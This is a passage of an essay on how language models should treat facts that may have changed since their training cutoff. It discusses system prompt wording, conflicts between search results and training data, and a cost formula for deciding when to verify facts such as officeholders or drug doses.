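The comparison with a well-informed person has limits. Such a person from Eastmere would know who was mayor in June 2026, while the model's training data may include nothing written about the town since 2021. The instruction on later events also requires more caution than such a person would show. Someone who had heard no news since June 2026, but knew it was now December, would be almost certain that the American midterm elections had taken place in November, and unsure only of the results.

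The instructions in Anthropic's archive of earlier prompts became broader over time. In January 2026, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 covered news that "occurred after this cutoff date". A month later, the prompt for Opus 4.6 also covered events that "might have occurred", which is more accurate, since the model usually can't tell whether they did. It also included an instruction to give a warning whenever later developments could have superseded the model's knowledge, which, read literally, applies even to the capital of France. The prompts leave the model to judge which facts are likely to have changed, and they also call for brief caveats.

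The Opus 4.6 prompt also contained a note stating that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these prompts closely, says that without the note the model would deny that Trump was president. He attributes this to the model's cutoff combined with its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. But the inauguration came four months before the model's reliable cutoff of May 2025. If Willison is right about the denials, the model could be wrong about a very prominent fact from a period it supposedly knew well. Such an answer would still have been false with "as of May 2025" added.

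In April 2026, Anthropic removed the note from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2026. Someone has to keep such a note up to date while it is in use.

Anthropic handled this problem better in another notice, which told a model about a suspension connected with export controls. The notice said that the events came after the training cutoff and that it was the model's only source for them. It told the model to confirm the events if asked, but to look for newer information if it could search. The notice therefore gave the report's source and warned that the report could go out of date, which most pages in a training corpus don't do.

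None of this shows what Anthropic tells Claude when search is available. Anthropic publishes one version of each current prompt, the one it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on, where the model needs guidance on when to search.

### Looking it up

Search can supply both a newer report and the date that training may have lost. If a model finds a council page from January 2026 naming Odell as mayor, the chance that he is still in office in June is about 92%, and the model can give the user the page's date. But search only helps if the user or the system decides to run it, and neither did when ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro.

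*LLMLagBench* warns in its introduction, without giving a measured rate, that models with search may fail to recognise questions that depend on time only implicitly, such as the one about lead, or may retrieve incomplete results. A model could look for such questions by checking whether a new law, appointment or study could have changed each fact in its reasoning, instead of looking for words like "current" in the user's question.

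A search can also make an answer worse, as Zhu and colleagues found with passages about former officeholders. A model that uses retrieval therefore needs a rule for conflicts between a page and what it learned in training.

When reliable reports disagree about who is mayor of Eastmere, the later one gives the better answer, whether the model learned it in training or found it in a search. A model that always prefers one of these sources will therefore sometimes give an outdated answer. Suppose the model learned from the 2021 article that Odell is mayor. If a search returns the 2019 council minutes naming Marsh, a model that follows Google Cloud's advice to treat the supplied context as the only source of truth will answer "Marsh". If the search instead returns a May 2025 notice naming a new mayor, a model that always relies on its training will answer "Odell".

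If the model doesn't have the date of the 2021 article, it can still compare a page's date with its training cutoff. A page written after the cutoff must be newer than anything the model learned in training. A page written before the cutoff may be older or newer than the article, so the model should search again or give both names with whatever dates it has. The model should be more careful with an undated page, because the search index may be out of date.

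### When to check

A model needs some way of deciding which facts to check, since searching for everything would make it slow and searching for nothing would leave it wrong about most mayors. The decision depends on the rate of change λ, the gap t since the report was written, the cost L to the user of acting on an outdated answer, and the cost C of checking. By the persistence formula, the chance that the fact has changed is 1 − exp(−λt). If a check would reliably reveal the change, it is worth making when

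(1 − exp(−λt)) × L > C

The table applies this to three reports, each three years old. It measures all losses in minutes of the user's time and assumes that a check takes one minute. The losses and rates are invented. The rate for a dose is lower than the earlier rate for guideline recommendations because it covers only the standard dose of an established drug.

| Fact | Rate per year | Chance of a change in 3 years | Cost of an outdated answer | Expected cost of not checking | Gap at which a check becomes worthwhile |
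|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capital city | 0.001 | 0.3% | 60 | 0.2 | 17 years |
| A local officeholder | 0.2 | 45% | 60 | 27 | 1 month |
| A drug dose | 0.02 | 6% | 10,000 | 582 | 2 days |

The model should name the capital city in the plain present tense without searching. Higher stakes can change that. A publisher about to print 50,000 school atlases should check every capital in them, because a mistake would lose it far more than the hour spent checking. Williamson's lottery example suggests an objection, which is that a chance of error too small to be worth checking may still be enough to rule out a flat assertion. But most people would say that someone who read three years ago that Paris is the capital of France still knows it. Anyone who disagrees can add "almost certainly" with little inconvenience to the user.

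Checking who holds a local office becomes worthwhile about a month after a model's cutoff. Developers usually take longer than that to release the model, so it should search for the officeholder from its first day in use. If it can't search, it should give the name with a date or a limit on the date, and suggest where to look. The user can then decide whether to check, since the user usually knows better than the model whether the purpose justifies the effort.

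The drug dose shows why the rate of change isn't enough by itself. The dose is far more likely than the mayor to be unchanged after three years, at about 94%, but an outdated dose could do serious harm. Even if the assumed rate were ten times too high, the expected loss from not checking would be about an hour. If a search has only a probability r of revealing a change, perhaps because it tends to return the same old guideline, the left side of the formula should be multiplied by r. A second search then adds little, and the user should consult the current official guidance or a pharmacist. A model that can't check should state how old its information may be and tell the user to confirm the dose before anyone takes the drug. In an emergency, C should include the harm done by waiting, which may be large enough that the model should give its best information at once and check afterwards.
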